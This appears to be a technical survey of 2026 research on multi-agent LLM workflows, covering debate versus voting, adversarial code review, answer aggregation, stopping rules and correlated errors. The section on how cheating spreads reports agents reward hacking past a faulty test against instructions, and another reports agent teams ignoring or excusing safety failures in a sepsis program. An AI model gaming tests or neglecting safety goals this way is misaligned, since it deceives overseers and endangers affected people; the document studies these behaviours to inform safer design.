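| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
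| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Debate did slightly better than voting on some question sets, including medical ones. But it did worse on average, and extra rounds of debate made it even worse.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple model of an agent. The agent gives each possible answer a weight and chooses answers in proportion to their weights. After each round, it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer. Suppose five agents start with a weight of 6 on the correct answer and 4 on a wrong one. Each is right with a probability of 60%, so on average three of the five are right. The expected probability after one round is:

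```
(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.6
```

The probability that an individual agent is right rises to 67% if four agents happen to be right and falls to 47% if only one is. These changes cancel out on average, so debate neither helps nor harms the individual agent. Mathematicians call this kind of process a martingale.

If five agents answer independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. In this example, a vote taken after one round of debate would be right only 67.5% of the time, because the debate pushes all five agents toward the same answer.

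The argument assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. Agents that can recognise good reasoning should do better than the model predicts, and agents persuaded by bad reasoning should do worse. Something like the second case seems to have happened in arithmetic, where a single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time and a vote was right 99% of the time, but the group was right only 67% of the time after three rounds of debate. A process that favoured neither right nor wrong answers would be unlikely to cause such a drop.

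Choi and colleagues also tried to bias the process towards correct answers. When they locked in every correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, the Qwen agents reached 83% after five rounds, but this method requires knowing the answers beforehand. A version that doesn't, in which an agent keeps any answer that matches the majority, reached 75%, slightly below a plain vote.

### When debate can beat a vote

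The replies published in 2026 mostly accept this calculation but question its assumptions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents it alongside a rival theory, in which debate can beat a vote if some agent starts with the correct answer. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a correct starting answer more likely by sampling extra answers and beginning the debate with the most varied ones. They also train agents to state how confident they are and to take the others' confidence into account. Their methods beat both ordinary debate and voting on six sets of questions. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) also trains models to criticise what they read. A workflow can easily start with varied answers, but it can't easily reproduce the training.

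*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often debate could improve on agents' first vote. In one test, four variants of the model Qwen3-4B answered 300 questions from several subjects. Their first vote was right on 72.3%. On another 11.7%, at least one agent was right but the others outvoted it. After five rounds of debate, the vote was right on 76.3%, but no agent was right on any of the remaining questions. So on at least 7.7% of the questions, every agent that had been right at the start had switched to a wrong answer.

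An exchange between agents beats a vote only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. Recovering half of the correct answers that were outvoted would add nearly six points here, but spoiling one in twelve of the answers the vote had right would cancel that gain. The potential gain can be similar with models from different companies. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), which used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the majority was right in 74.3% of debates and overruled a correct minority in another 10%.

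Zhao and colleagues also show that agents respond to the content of each other's reasoning, not just to how many agents give each answer. The researchers took reasoning for a correct and a wrong answer, removed any mention of the answers, and matched the texts in length. The reasoning for the correct answer moved models further towards it than the reasoning for the wrong answer did.

Zhao and colleagues' overall comparison of debate and voting is less convincing. With Qwen3-4B, ordinary debate averaged 74.8% over eight sets of questions, and voting on a similar budget averaged 71.6%. Nearly four-fifths of this lead comes from a single set of 60 questions on moral topics. They themselves conclude that debate isn't generally better than voting.

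### How agreement loses its value

Debate can slightly improve accuracy while making agreement between agents less informative. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared three debating agents with three that reconsidered their own answers for the same number of rounds without seeing anyone else's. This separates the effect of the exchange from that of extra thinking time.

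| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after debate, compared with the first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 (inconclusive) | +1.2 |
| Questions where all three agents agree on a wrong answer, compared with reconsidering alone | +3.1 points | +7.4 | +3.6 |
| Changed answers already settled before the agent wrote its reasoning: debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| The same, reconsidering alone | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |

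For the last two rows, Batra and colleagues made agents answer before writing any reasoning. When an agent changed its answer in a debate, it had already settled on the new one by then about half to two-thirds of the time. The reasoning it then wrote often looks more like a justification than a reconsideration, so a transcript full of careful arguments is weak evidence that the agents weighed them.

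They also estimated how many independent opinions the group still had. If *ρ* is the correlation between the agents' successes and failures, three agents are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2*ρ) independent voters, which is three when *ρ* is 0 and one when it is 1. On questions where the agents first disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left the equivalent of 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reconsidered alone. When two agents initially gave the same answer and the group later became unanimous, it adopted that answer 73 to 83% of the time.

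Agents were also influenced more by a message when the prompt said the speaker had a strong track record than when it called the speaker a professor. A script that introduces an answer as the work of "our most reliable reviewer" therefore pushes agents to accept the answer without giving them more evidence for it.

All three models are small, and larger ones may resist persuasion better. Still, saving the agents' first answers before they see each other's work takes almost no extra work, and the final report can then show whether three agents reached an answer separately or one convinced the other two. Limiting the number of rounds also helps. Debates usually end in agreement, but in *Analyze–Compose–Execute*, Gu, Wang and colleagues saw agents that kept adopting each other's answers and never converged.

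### Adversarial Review

An exchange can also be much narrower than a debate. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) uses three agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main agent writes code, a reviewer looks for bugs, and a critic challenges the review. The reviewer and critic answer each other for up to five rounds, and no agent may change the code during that time. Once they agree, the main agent edits the code and a new review begins. The process stops when the reviewer and critic immediately agree that the code has no flaws.

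They first tested this on 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, 57 of them hard.

| Method | Agents | Problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| One agent reviews its own code | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Two separate reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 |
| MARS: three separate reviewers and an agent that combines their reviews | 5 | 82% | 39 |
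| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 |

Adding one or two separate reviewers did not improve results, but MARS did. Adversarial Review did better than MARS with fewer agents, though only by about five problems. Some of the gain may come from extra revisions. The main agent edits its code only once after a review by one or two separate reviewers, and MARS allows at most two rounds, while Adversarial Review can go through more versions.

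Adversarial Review scored lowest of the four methods tested at writing reviews. The test used SWE-PRBench, which contains 100 real pull requests and has an AI judge compare an agent's comments with those of the human reviewers. Adversarial Review had an F1 score of 0.457, compared with 0.495 for a single reviewer, 0.501 for MARS and 0.503 for two separate reviewers.

Qiu and Gill examined two of the failures. In one, the reviewer reported a real bug and a few tentative concerns. The critic accepted them all and added another speculative bug, and the judge marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. In the other, the reviewer approved the code, and the critic correctly objected that it contained a bug. The reviewer confidently dismissed the objection without citing any code, and the critic gave in. As a result, the final review didn't mention the bug, which the separate reviewers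 in MARS had caught.

Qiu and Gill call this false consensus, and they tried to prevent it by changing only the prompts. The critic now had to choose one of three verdicts:

- agreement with the review
- disagreement, with a citation of code that contradicts the reviewer
- a concern that it can't support with contradicting code

If the critic raises a concern, the reviewer must cite code that confirms or refutes the reported bug and keep or drop the finding accordingly, so a confident tone no longer decides the outcome. With these rules, F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested.

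The new score probably overstates the method's benefit, because Qiu and Gill wrote the rules after studying failures on the same benchmark they then used to measure the improvement. The lead over two separate reviewers is also only 0.03. But the rule is easy to adopt, and a script can enforce it by rejecting any disagreement that doesn't cite a file and line.

The last test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Claude Code followed the method from written instructions, without a program to enforce the steps. It solved 75.2% of the issues, compared with 72.6% for MARS and 71.6% for one attempt. That is 18 more issues than one attempt solved, a difference that could be chance, and the method used about 4.5 times as many tokens.

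Two of these issues show how the exchange can help or harm. In Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, clearing a chart also erased its settings for hidden labels. A single attempt and MARS both restored the settings afterwards, and both fixes failed the tests. The reviewer in Adversarial Review made the same mistake, but the critic noticed it. The main agent then changed the code that erased the settings, and this fix passed.

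The other issue asked for one new option in Astropy, a library for astronomers. The reviewer raised the case of a user calling a related function separately, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the task. The main agent added code for that case and removed a setting that the program still needed, so the fix failed. A single attempt had passed with a smaller change. Requiring evidence wouldn't necessarily prevent this kind of error, so the critic should also check whether each proposed change belongs to the task.

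### How cheating spreads

Agents can influence one another just by reading each other's finished work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade special treatment of the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it got past the faulty test anyway, for instance by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

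In some experiments, agents worked in teams and could open a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest solutions. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

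Even without a planted example, 33% of team members cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

Rejecting a cheat didn't always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but every cheat still went into the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw one cheated too. Vaid suggests that cheats spread because agents seem to treat the "accepted" label as permission and because the code shows them how to pass the test. A rejection removes the permission but leaves the code visible. Keeping rejected work out of later prompts might remove both, but Vaid hasn't tested this.

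Warnings worked mainly when they came early. If the record didn't label the cheat, a warning from an honest teammate in the team's chat reduced cheating to 20%. If the record had already labelled it as accepted, 82% still cheated after the same warning. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the code of six neighbours, a single planted cheater led to 30% of agents cheating three rounds after the first exposure, compared with 12% when there were warnings.

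An accepted cheat has less influence on later work when a new agent takes over with a fresh context. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat continued to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This favours the usual workflow design of giving each piece of work to a new sub-agent, but the protection is much weaker if the script shows new agents the accepted work of earlier ones as examples.

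These rates don't carry over directly to ordinary work, where an honest solution can usually pass. Most of the experiments also used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this result doesn't extend to all Claude models.

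### Who is responsible for the whole

Splitting a job can weaken checking even if the agents barely communicate. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the programmers couldn't message one another.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of those 28 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 costs an average of $1,445 per patient, even with no false alarms. The experiment therefore measures which goal the agents give up.

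Teams gave up more of the safety goal than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behaviour alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave on a different task.

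Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they noticed its failures less often. When they did notice one, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to someone else. Accounting for these behaviours reduced the average gap from 24 to 4 points. This evidence is suggestive but observational, and an AI model identified the behaviours in the transcripts. On the recommender task, the same behaviours explained little of the gap.

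The table shows how several changes affected the safety score, averaged over five models, in percentage points compared with the ordinary team.

| Change | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 (inconclusive) | +4.3 |
| Written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| One programmer named as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (inconclusive) |
| Safety lead and specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |
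| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. Telling every programmer that they were responsible didn't reliably help, and neither did having them review one another's work, even when told to look for safety problems. But a named lead alone did little for the recommender, so it is safer to combine a lead with a written specification.

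In the search for missing permission checks, the script could add an agent with a similar role. That agent would be responsible for the whole search rather than one file or report, and could start further searches to cover anything the others missed.

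## Combining answers and deciding when to stop

After a script has collected answers, checks and objections, it must combine them into one result and decide whether to run another round. Both steps can waste good work. Meng and Zhang (2026), in *ODSA*, had three models answer difficult questions many times and took a majority vote. When at least one answer was correct, the vote failed to return it in 32 to 47% of cases, depending on the model.

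### Majority votes

A vote only works if a program can identify which answers are the same. That is easy for multiple-choice questions, harder for numbers (0.5 and 1/2 should count together) and rarely possible for code. Ten agents can write ten correct sorting functions that differ in every line, and each function gets one vote. Meng and Zhang left voting out of their programming tests for this reason.

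When agents answer in free text, another model can group the answers that mean the same thing, but its mistakes then affect the vote count. Suppose three of five agents give the right answer in different words, and the other two give the same wrong answer. If the model treats the three wordings as different answers, each gets one vote and the wrong answer wins with two.

For lists of findings, the script can count how many agents reported each item and keep the items above a threshold. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 open-source projects fixed over 18 months, and had agents search the code as it was before the fixes. One run of the model Muse Spark 1.3 found 15.9% of these bugs on average, while five runs together found 26.7%. Keeping only the findings common to all ten runs of another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, raised the share that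 matched a fixed bug from 7.0% to 10.5%. Both shares are low partly because the maintainers haven't fixed every real bug. A panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of the unmatched findings in a sample.

Repetition is a better sign of correctness in some tasks than in others. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), models ran the same security scan five times. Of the known flaws they found, 85% appeared in all five scans, compared with 14% of the reports that matched no known flaw. The known flaws came from Snyk's own scanner, so some of the unmatched reports may have been real flaws. Requiring many agents to report a flaw would also discard real flaws that only one agent noticed.

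### Judges and tournaments

A judge reads all the candidates and picks one, so it can handle programs and prose. The candidates have to fit in its context window, and the script has to parse its choice correctly. In Meng and Zhang's test, a judge running on Gemma 4 31B tended to reply in prose instead of with only a number, and the script took the first number in the reply as the judge's choice. Accuracy fell to 37.3%, below the 42.7% of a single attempt. A schema that requires a candidate number would prevent this failure.

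With two candidates, a script can expose a judge's bias towards one position by trying both orders, but eight candidates have 40,320 possible orders.

A tournament avoids this by comparing candidates two at a time. For eight candidates, a knockout takes seven comparisons. A round robin compares every pair, which takes 28 comparisons, or 56 if each pair is compared in both orders. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) lists earlier systems of both kinds.

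The knockout takes fewer comparisons than a round robin, but a single wrong verdict can eliminate the best candidate. Suppose only one of the eight candidates is correct, and the judge prefers it to a wrong one 80% of the time. The correct candidate has to win three comparisons in a row, so it wins the knockout only 51% of the time. In a round robin it wins 5.6 of its seven comparisons on average, and it can often still win the tournament after one or two wrong verdicts. Both kinds of tournament produce a winner even when every candidate is wrong, so the winner still needs a check.

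Tournaments can also sort long lists. Anthropic suggests them for ordering more than 1,000 items, such as support tickets by severity, because the list won't fit in one prompt and sorting quality declines as the list grows. A separate agent makes each comparison, and the script records the results. Agents can also sort items into broad groups in parallel before the script merges the groups.

### Writing a new answer from several

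In synthesis, an agent reads several candidates and writes a new answer. It can combine the correct first half of one solution with the correct second half of another, so the result may be right even if every candidate was wrong.

The agent may also combine parts that don't fit together, such as a function that returns prices in euros and another that expects cents. It still has to recognise which candidates are better. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) treats accurate ranking as a requirement for synthesis as well as for selection.

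Synthesis often happens after the verifiers have finished, so the new text goes unchecked. The final agent might merge two findings that only looked alike, or drop the label "unverified" from a claim. A script can catch some of these errors by numbering every finding, requiring the final agent to cite the numbers, and comparing the cited numbers with the list of findings that survived verification.

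### ODSA

ODSA, short for Orchestrated Discovery and Self-Aggregation, combines synthesis with a refuter. A model acts as the orchestrator and decides turn by turn what to do next, so ODSA is closer to ordinary delegation than to a scripted workflow. The orchestrator never works on the problem itself. It has three actions:

- Discover: a new worker solves the problem from scratch, using an approach that the orchestrator names.
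- Compare: a worker reads several earlier solutions and writes a better one, or tries another strategy if they all look wrong.
- Accept: the orchestrator proposes a solution as final, and a verifier tries to refute it.

The same model fills every role. When an answer is a program, the orchestrator's context keeps it in full, but for other questions it keeps only the answer and a numbered summary of the reasoning. The summary helps because two workers can reach the same answer through the same mistake. According to the orchestrator's instructions, early agreement is "usually the same obvious route taken twice", and the orchestrator should trust a comparison most, because the worker making it has read the most, then a check, then the number of matching answers.

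The verifier sees the problem and the proposed answer or program, but not the reasoning behind it. On non-programming questions, it is told to assume that the answer is wrong, substitute it back into the problem's conditions, look for a counterexample and try boundary cases. If it finds no error, it must also solve the problem itself before accepting the answer. If it disputes the answer, it supplies its own, which is added to the other candidates.

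ODSA limits both worker calls and acceptances. The orchestrator starts with 20 worker calls, and once it has used them it can only accept a solution. If the verifier disputes that solution, the allowance resets to 20. Because a verifier that disputed everything could keep a run going forever, the orchestrator also gets only five acceptances, and ODSA returns the fifth without verification. A run can therefore use up to 100 worker calls and still end with an unchecked answer. The answer goes unchecked only when the verifier has already rejected four proposals.

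Meng and Zhang tested ODSA on 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions written by experts, and 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They ran each test three times. The table shows accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam. All methods except the single attempt cost about the same per question.

| Method | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
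| One attempt | 42.7% | 45.3% | 62.0% |
| Repeated self-revision | 54.0% | 44.0% | 64.0% |
| Majority vote | 44.7% | 49.3% | 65.3% |
| Choice by a judge | 37.3% | 53.3% | 74.7% |
| Synthesis | 60.7% | 52.7% | 69.3% |
| ODSA | 60.7% | 50.0% | 75.3% |

ODSA scored 4.7 to 18.0 percentage points higher than a single attempt on Humanity's Last Exam and 0.6 to 14.0 points higher on LiveCodeBench, but it cost 9 to 22 times as much. Its advantage over the other expensive methods was much smaller. Plain synthesis matched it with Gemma and beat it with GPT-OSS, and a judge came within a point of it with DeepSeek. Averaged over both tests and all three models, ODSA gained 9.0 points over a single attempt and synthesis gained 7.4. With only 50 problems, each is worth two points, and the three runs reused the same problems.

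ODSA's most distinctive result is that it returned a correct answer 80.6 to 81.9% of the time when at least one of its candidates was correct, compared with 45.9 to 79.5% for the vote, the judge and plain synthesis. But ODSA seems to have had a correct candidate less often. Dividing each method's overall accuracy by its rate above gives the approximate share of questions with a correct candidate. For GPT-OSS, this is 62% with ODSA and about 75% with the vote, and the gaps for the other two models are smaller but in the same direction. ODSA probably produces fewer independent attempts because it spends part of its budget on comparing and checking. Its high rate may also make it look slightly better than it is, if the questions on which it found a correct candidate were easier on average.

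The verifier's contribution is unclear. Without it, accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam fell by 4.0 points with GPT-OSS and 3.3 with DeepSeek, but rose by 3.3 with Gemma. All three changes are within the variation between runs. The verifier and the extra work that followed its disputes raised the cost by between a third and slightly more than 100%. Removing comparisons lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 2.0 points, even though about half to three-quarters of the final answers came from comparisons. Letting workers choose their own approaches raised accuracy by 7.3 points with GPT-OSS but lowered it by 3.3 with DeepSeek.

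### Stopping when agents agree

Agreement between answers is the stopping signal that takes the least compute to check. *BARS* (2026) describes one rule that stops sampling as soon as a few answers in a row are identical. If it reaches a limit before that happens, it takes the most common answer. This saves many calls on questions that a model always answers the same way.

Stopping here shows that the model tends to give this answer, but the answer may still be wrong. Even when every sample gives the same answer, the formula in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) requires more than 50 samples to prove, with a 5% risk of error, that the answer is the model's most common one. The paper concludes that this is too late to save any samples at ordinary sampling budgets. Its experiments use a rule that can stop after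 nine samples but lacks the guarantee. *CITE* (2026) offers another rule with a guarantee, but it too certifies only that an answer is the most common.

A more careful rule first tests whether agreement is informative. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Morandi (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google debate, and a judge scored how closely their positions matched after each round. Morandi used 40 questions of each type to learn which scores usually accompany useful agreement. The program adds up the evidence from each round's score and stops the debate when the total is strong enough.

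On school mathematics problems, the rule stopped after an average of 1.01 rounds, so the agents rarely debated. Accuracy was 97.0% with about four calls per question, compared with 99.0% for five fixed rounds, which took 15 calls. On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the judge's scores were about the same for right and wrong answers, so the evidence did not accumulate and 99.5% of debates ran to the limit of eight rounds. They used 2.1 times as many calls as five fixed rounds, for about the same accuracy. The rule wasted calls on these questions, but the user can tell from the long debates that agreement reveals little about correctness, which would stay hidden under a rule that stops whenever all agents agree.

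### Stopping when no refutation succeeds

When a workflow stops because no refutation succeeded, the value of that result depends on how often its refuters pass wrong answers and how many answers they rejected first. Suppose a refuter passes 30% of wrong answers, and the script replaces each rejected answer with a new one until one passes. If the agents never find the right answer, the chance that a wrong one passes is 30% after one attempt and 76% after four. The rule "repeat until no refutation succeeds" therefore gives weaker evidence the longer the loop runs. In one of Anthropic's sample prompts, which follows this rule, Claude must propose competing theories about a test that fails about once in 50 runs, and not stop until one theory survives the evidence. If the evidence is weak, some theory will eventually survive. The final report should therefore include how many earlier answers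 the refuters rejected.

### Stopping when the budget runs out

Every workflow needs a limit on rounds, calls or tokens, because the conditions in the other stopping rules may never be met. Reaching the limit is not evidence that the answer is right or wrong. In Claude Code, a user can set a token limit by adding a phrase such as "use 10k tokens" to the prompt.

The script should record that the limit ended the run, since an answer cut off mid-dispute can look the same as one that survived every check. A run can also deadlock before it reaches the limit. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulated jury that could argue for up to 150 turns but stopped after three consecutive votes in which no juror changed sides. If the jurors were still divided at that point, a larger budget of turns would probably not have helped.

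When a workflow reaches its limit, it can also pass the question to a person. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), three models debate for up to four rounds. After each round, the system measures the group's support for the leading answer and that answer's lead over the second. It then looks up earlier debates with similar values and known answers, and calculates a cautious estimate of how often the leading answer was right. If the estimate is high enough, the system acts on the answer. If it is still too low after the last round, a person decides.

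On the question sets where the system acted, it answered up to 84% of questions without a person, with up to 96% accuracy. On other sets, it deferred instead of guessing. Simple confidence thresholds could do about as well after tuning for each task, so the system's main advantage is that the user can choose an acceptable error rate beforehand. However, it needs hundreds of earlier debates on similar questions with known answers, which a workflow that Claude writes for a new job won't have.

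### Stopping when a round finds nothing new

When the number of flaws is unknown, a search often runs until a round finds nothing new. Let *q* be the chance that one round finds a particular flaw. If rounds are independent, the chance that all *k* rounds miss it is (1 − *q*)^*k*.

| Chance of being found per round | Still unfound after 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
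| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 2% | 94% | 90% | 82% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Extra rounds quickly find flaws that agents notice half the time, but barely help with flaws that agents rarely notice. If the agents can't see a flaw, perhaps because the file containing it is missing from their file list, no number of extra rounds will find it.

A round can also find nothing new by luck. If ten flaws remain and each has a 5% chance of being found per round, the next round has a 60% chance of finding none of them. A script that stops after one empty round would then miss all ten. Requiring three empty rounds in a row reduces the chance of missing all ten to 21%, but adds two rounds even when there is nothing left to find.

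The opposite problem is that new findings may never stop. In Paina and colleagues' test, five runs of GPT-5.6 Luna produced 5,689 distinct findings, and five more raised the total to 7,472. A loop that waited for a run with nothing new would have continued for a long time. A code base has a finite number of bugs, so if the list keeps growing without limit, most of it must eventually be false findings. The script should therefore verify each new finding before deciding whether the round found anything, as Hermes Agent does.

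### Estimating how many flaws remain

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, can estimate how much a search has missed. Biologists catch, mark and release some animals, then later check how many in a second catch have marks. A script can apply the same method to two searches for flaws.

Suppose one search finds 40 flaws, another finds 35, and 28 appear in both lists. Together they have found 40 + 35 − 28 = 47. The second search found 28 of the first search's 40 flaws, or 70%. If it also found 70% of all flaws, its 35 findings are 70% of the total:

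```
estimated total = (40 × 35) / 28 = 50
```

About three flaws would then remain. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that, within each search, every flaw is equally easy to find. AI agents are unlikely to meet either condition. If another 30 flaws are invisible to both searches, the true total is 80, but the estimate stays the same because none of the three numbers in the formula changes.

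Flaws that are merely hard to find can cause the same error. Suppose each search has an 80% chance of finding each of 40 easy flaws and a 10% chance of finding each of 40 hard ones. On average, each search finds 36 flaws, with 26 in common, and the formula again gives a total of about 50 instead of 80. The overlap consists almost entirely of easy flaws, which makes both searches look more thorough than they are.

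Results from PROBE suggest that models do share such blind spots. When all nine runs of GPT-5.6 Luna missed a bug that maintainers later fixed, other models found it only 5% of the time, compared with 87% when all nine runs had found it. Using a different model for the second search may therefore help less than it seems.

*The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of the method to real code. Its system uses rules derived from past security flaws to select suspicious places in the code, and agents then judge each place. The system scanned Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with the same model and the same 8,115 places. Each scan reported 125 to 147 problems, and together they reported 243 different ones. Only 56 appeared in all ten scans, and 55 appeared in just one. The method used the number of problems found in only one or two scans to estimate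 a total of about 302, which would mean that the ten scans had found 80% of what such scans could report.

This version of Pillow also contained 21 security flaws that became public later. Only five were among the 8,115 places, and the ten scans reported four of them at least once. The other 16 never reached the agents, because the rules didn't select the code or a filter removed it. The 80% figure therefore describes only how thoroughly the agents judged the places they received. Wu and colleagues make the same distinction. They also hadn't confirmed that the 243 reported problems were real.

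Errors in the lists can also raise the estimate. If a script fails to recognise seven of the 28 shared flaws as duplicates, the estimated total in the first example rises from 50 to 67. False findings that only one search reports also raise the estimate, because they lengthen the lists without adding to the overlap. The workflow should therefore verify findings and merge duplicates before estimating the total.

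*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows how much a different kind of evidence can help. It estimates how many actions an agent took when every log had lost some of them. Two logs recorded activity as it happened, and a third source recorded the system's final state. With all three, the estimated range contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs analysed. With only the two activity logs, which lost records during the same outages, the range contained the true count in 10. In related simulations, dependence between what the logs lost and what the final record could show made most estimates wrong, and nothing in the results indicated the error.

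Two agents that read the same code resemble the two activity logs. When looking for missing permission checks, the second agent could instead send requests to a test copy of the service and record which ones change data without permission. This might reveal unprotected routes in files that no agent opened.

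## Why agents can agree and all be wrong

Sub-agents in a workflow can make the same mistake without seeing one another's answers, because they usually share a model, instructions and files. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent agents, which would rarely make the same mistake. Conformity adds to the problem when agents discuss their answers.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

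In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose five voters answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

```
3 right:  10 × 0.7³ × 0.3²  =  0.309
4 right:   5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3   =  0.360
5 right:       0.7⁵         =  0.168
total                          0.837
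```

The majority is right about 84% of the time. This rises to 92% with 11 voters and 97% with 21, and it approaches 100% as the group grows.

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the assumptions of the original theorem. There are exactly two options, every voter picks one, and the majority decides. The voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and they vote independently. Later versions allow unequal competence, but it matters a great deal that voters are independent and more likely to be right than wrong. If each of the five voters is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, and adding more voters like them lowers that percentage further.

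High average accuracy doesn't guarantee that an agent is reliable on a particular claim. An agent that is right about 95% of easy claims and 20% of subtle ones has an overall accuracy of 80% if a fifth of the claims are subtle. On the subtle claims, a vote among such agents is right less often than a single agent.

The theorem's two assumptions, that votes are independent and that each agent is better than chance, are also hard to satisfy at once. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) cites an argument that the theorem's premises can't all hold together. When agents vote on a mixture of easy and subtle claims, their votes aren't independent, because one agent's error suggests that the claim is subtle and that the others have erred too. Votes on a single claim may be independent, but nobody knows whether the agents are better than chance on that claim.

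### Effective votes

Let *r* be the correlation between two agents' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same claims. Averaging *n* independent votes divides the random variation of a single vote by *n*. If the errors are correlated, it divides the variation only by

```
       n
---------------
 1 + (n − 1) r
```

This is the effective number of votes, which Batra and colleagues used for groups of three in their report on debating agents. At *r* = 0.5, nine agents count as 9/5 = 1.8 independent voters.

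| Correlation | 3 agents | 9 agents | 100 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

The upper limit is 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.5 no number of agents counts as more than two.

### A mistake that every agent shares

The correlation is an average over all claims, so it can hide rare cases in which every agent fails. Suppose ten agents judge yes-or-no claims, and each is normally right 80% of the time, independently of the others. But on 5% of claims, something misleads all ten into the same mistake, such as an outdated comment in `orders.py` stating that every caller checks permissions.

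```
unanimous and right:  0.95 × 0.8¹⁰          =  10.2%
unanimous and wrong:  0.95 × 0.2¹⁰ + 0.05   =   5.0%
right, if unanimous:  10.2 / (10.2 + 5.0)   =   67%
```

Without the shared mistake, a unanimous verdict would be wrong about once in a million times.

The drop is so large because even when each of the ten agents is 80% accurate, at least one errs on about nine claims in ten. But when they all share a mistake, they always agree. Out of 1,000 claims, the agents would agree on about 102 correct verdicts and 50 wrong ones, and both look the same to the user.

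| Agents | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.8% | 8.8% | 87% |
| 3 | 48.6% | 5.8% | 89% |
| 5 | 31.1% | 5.0% | 86% |
| 10 | 10.2% | 5.0% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 5.0% | 18% |

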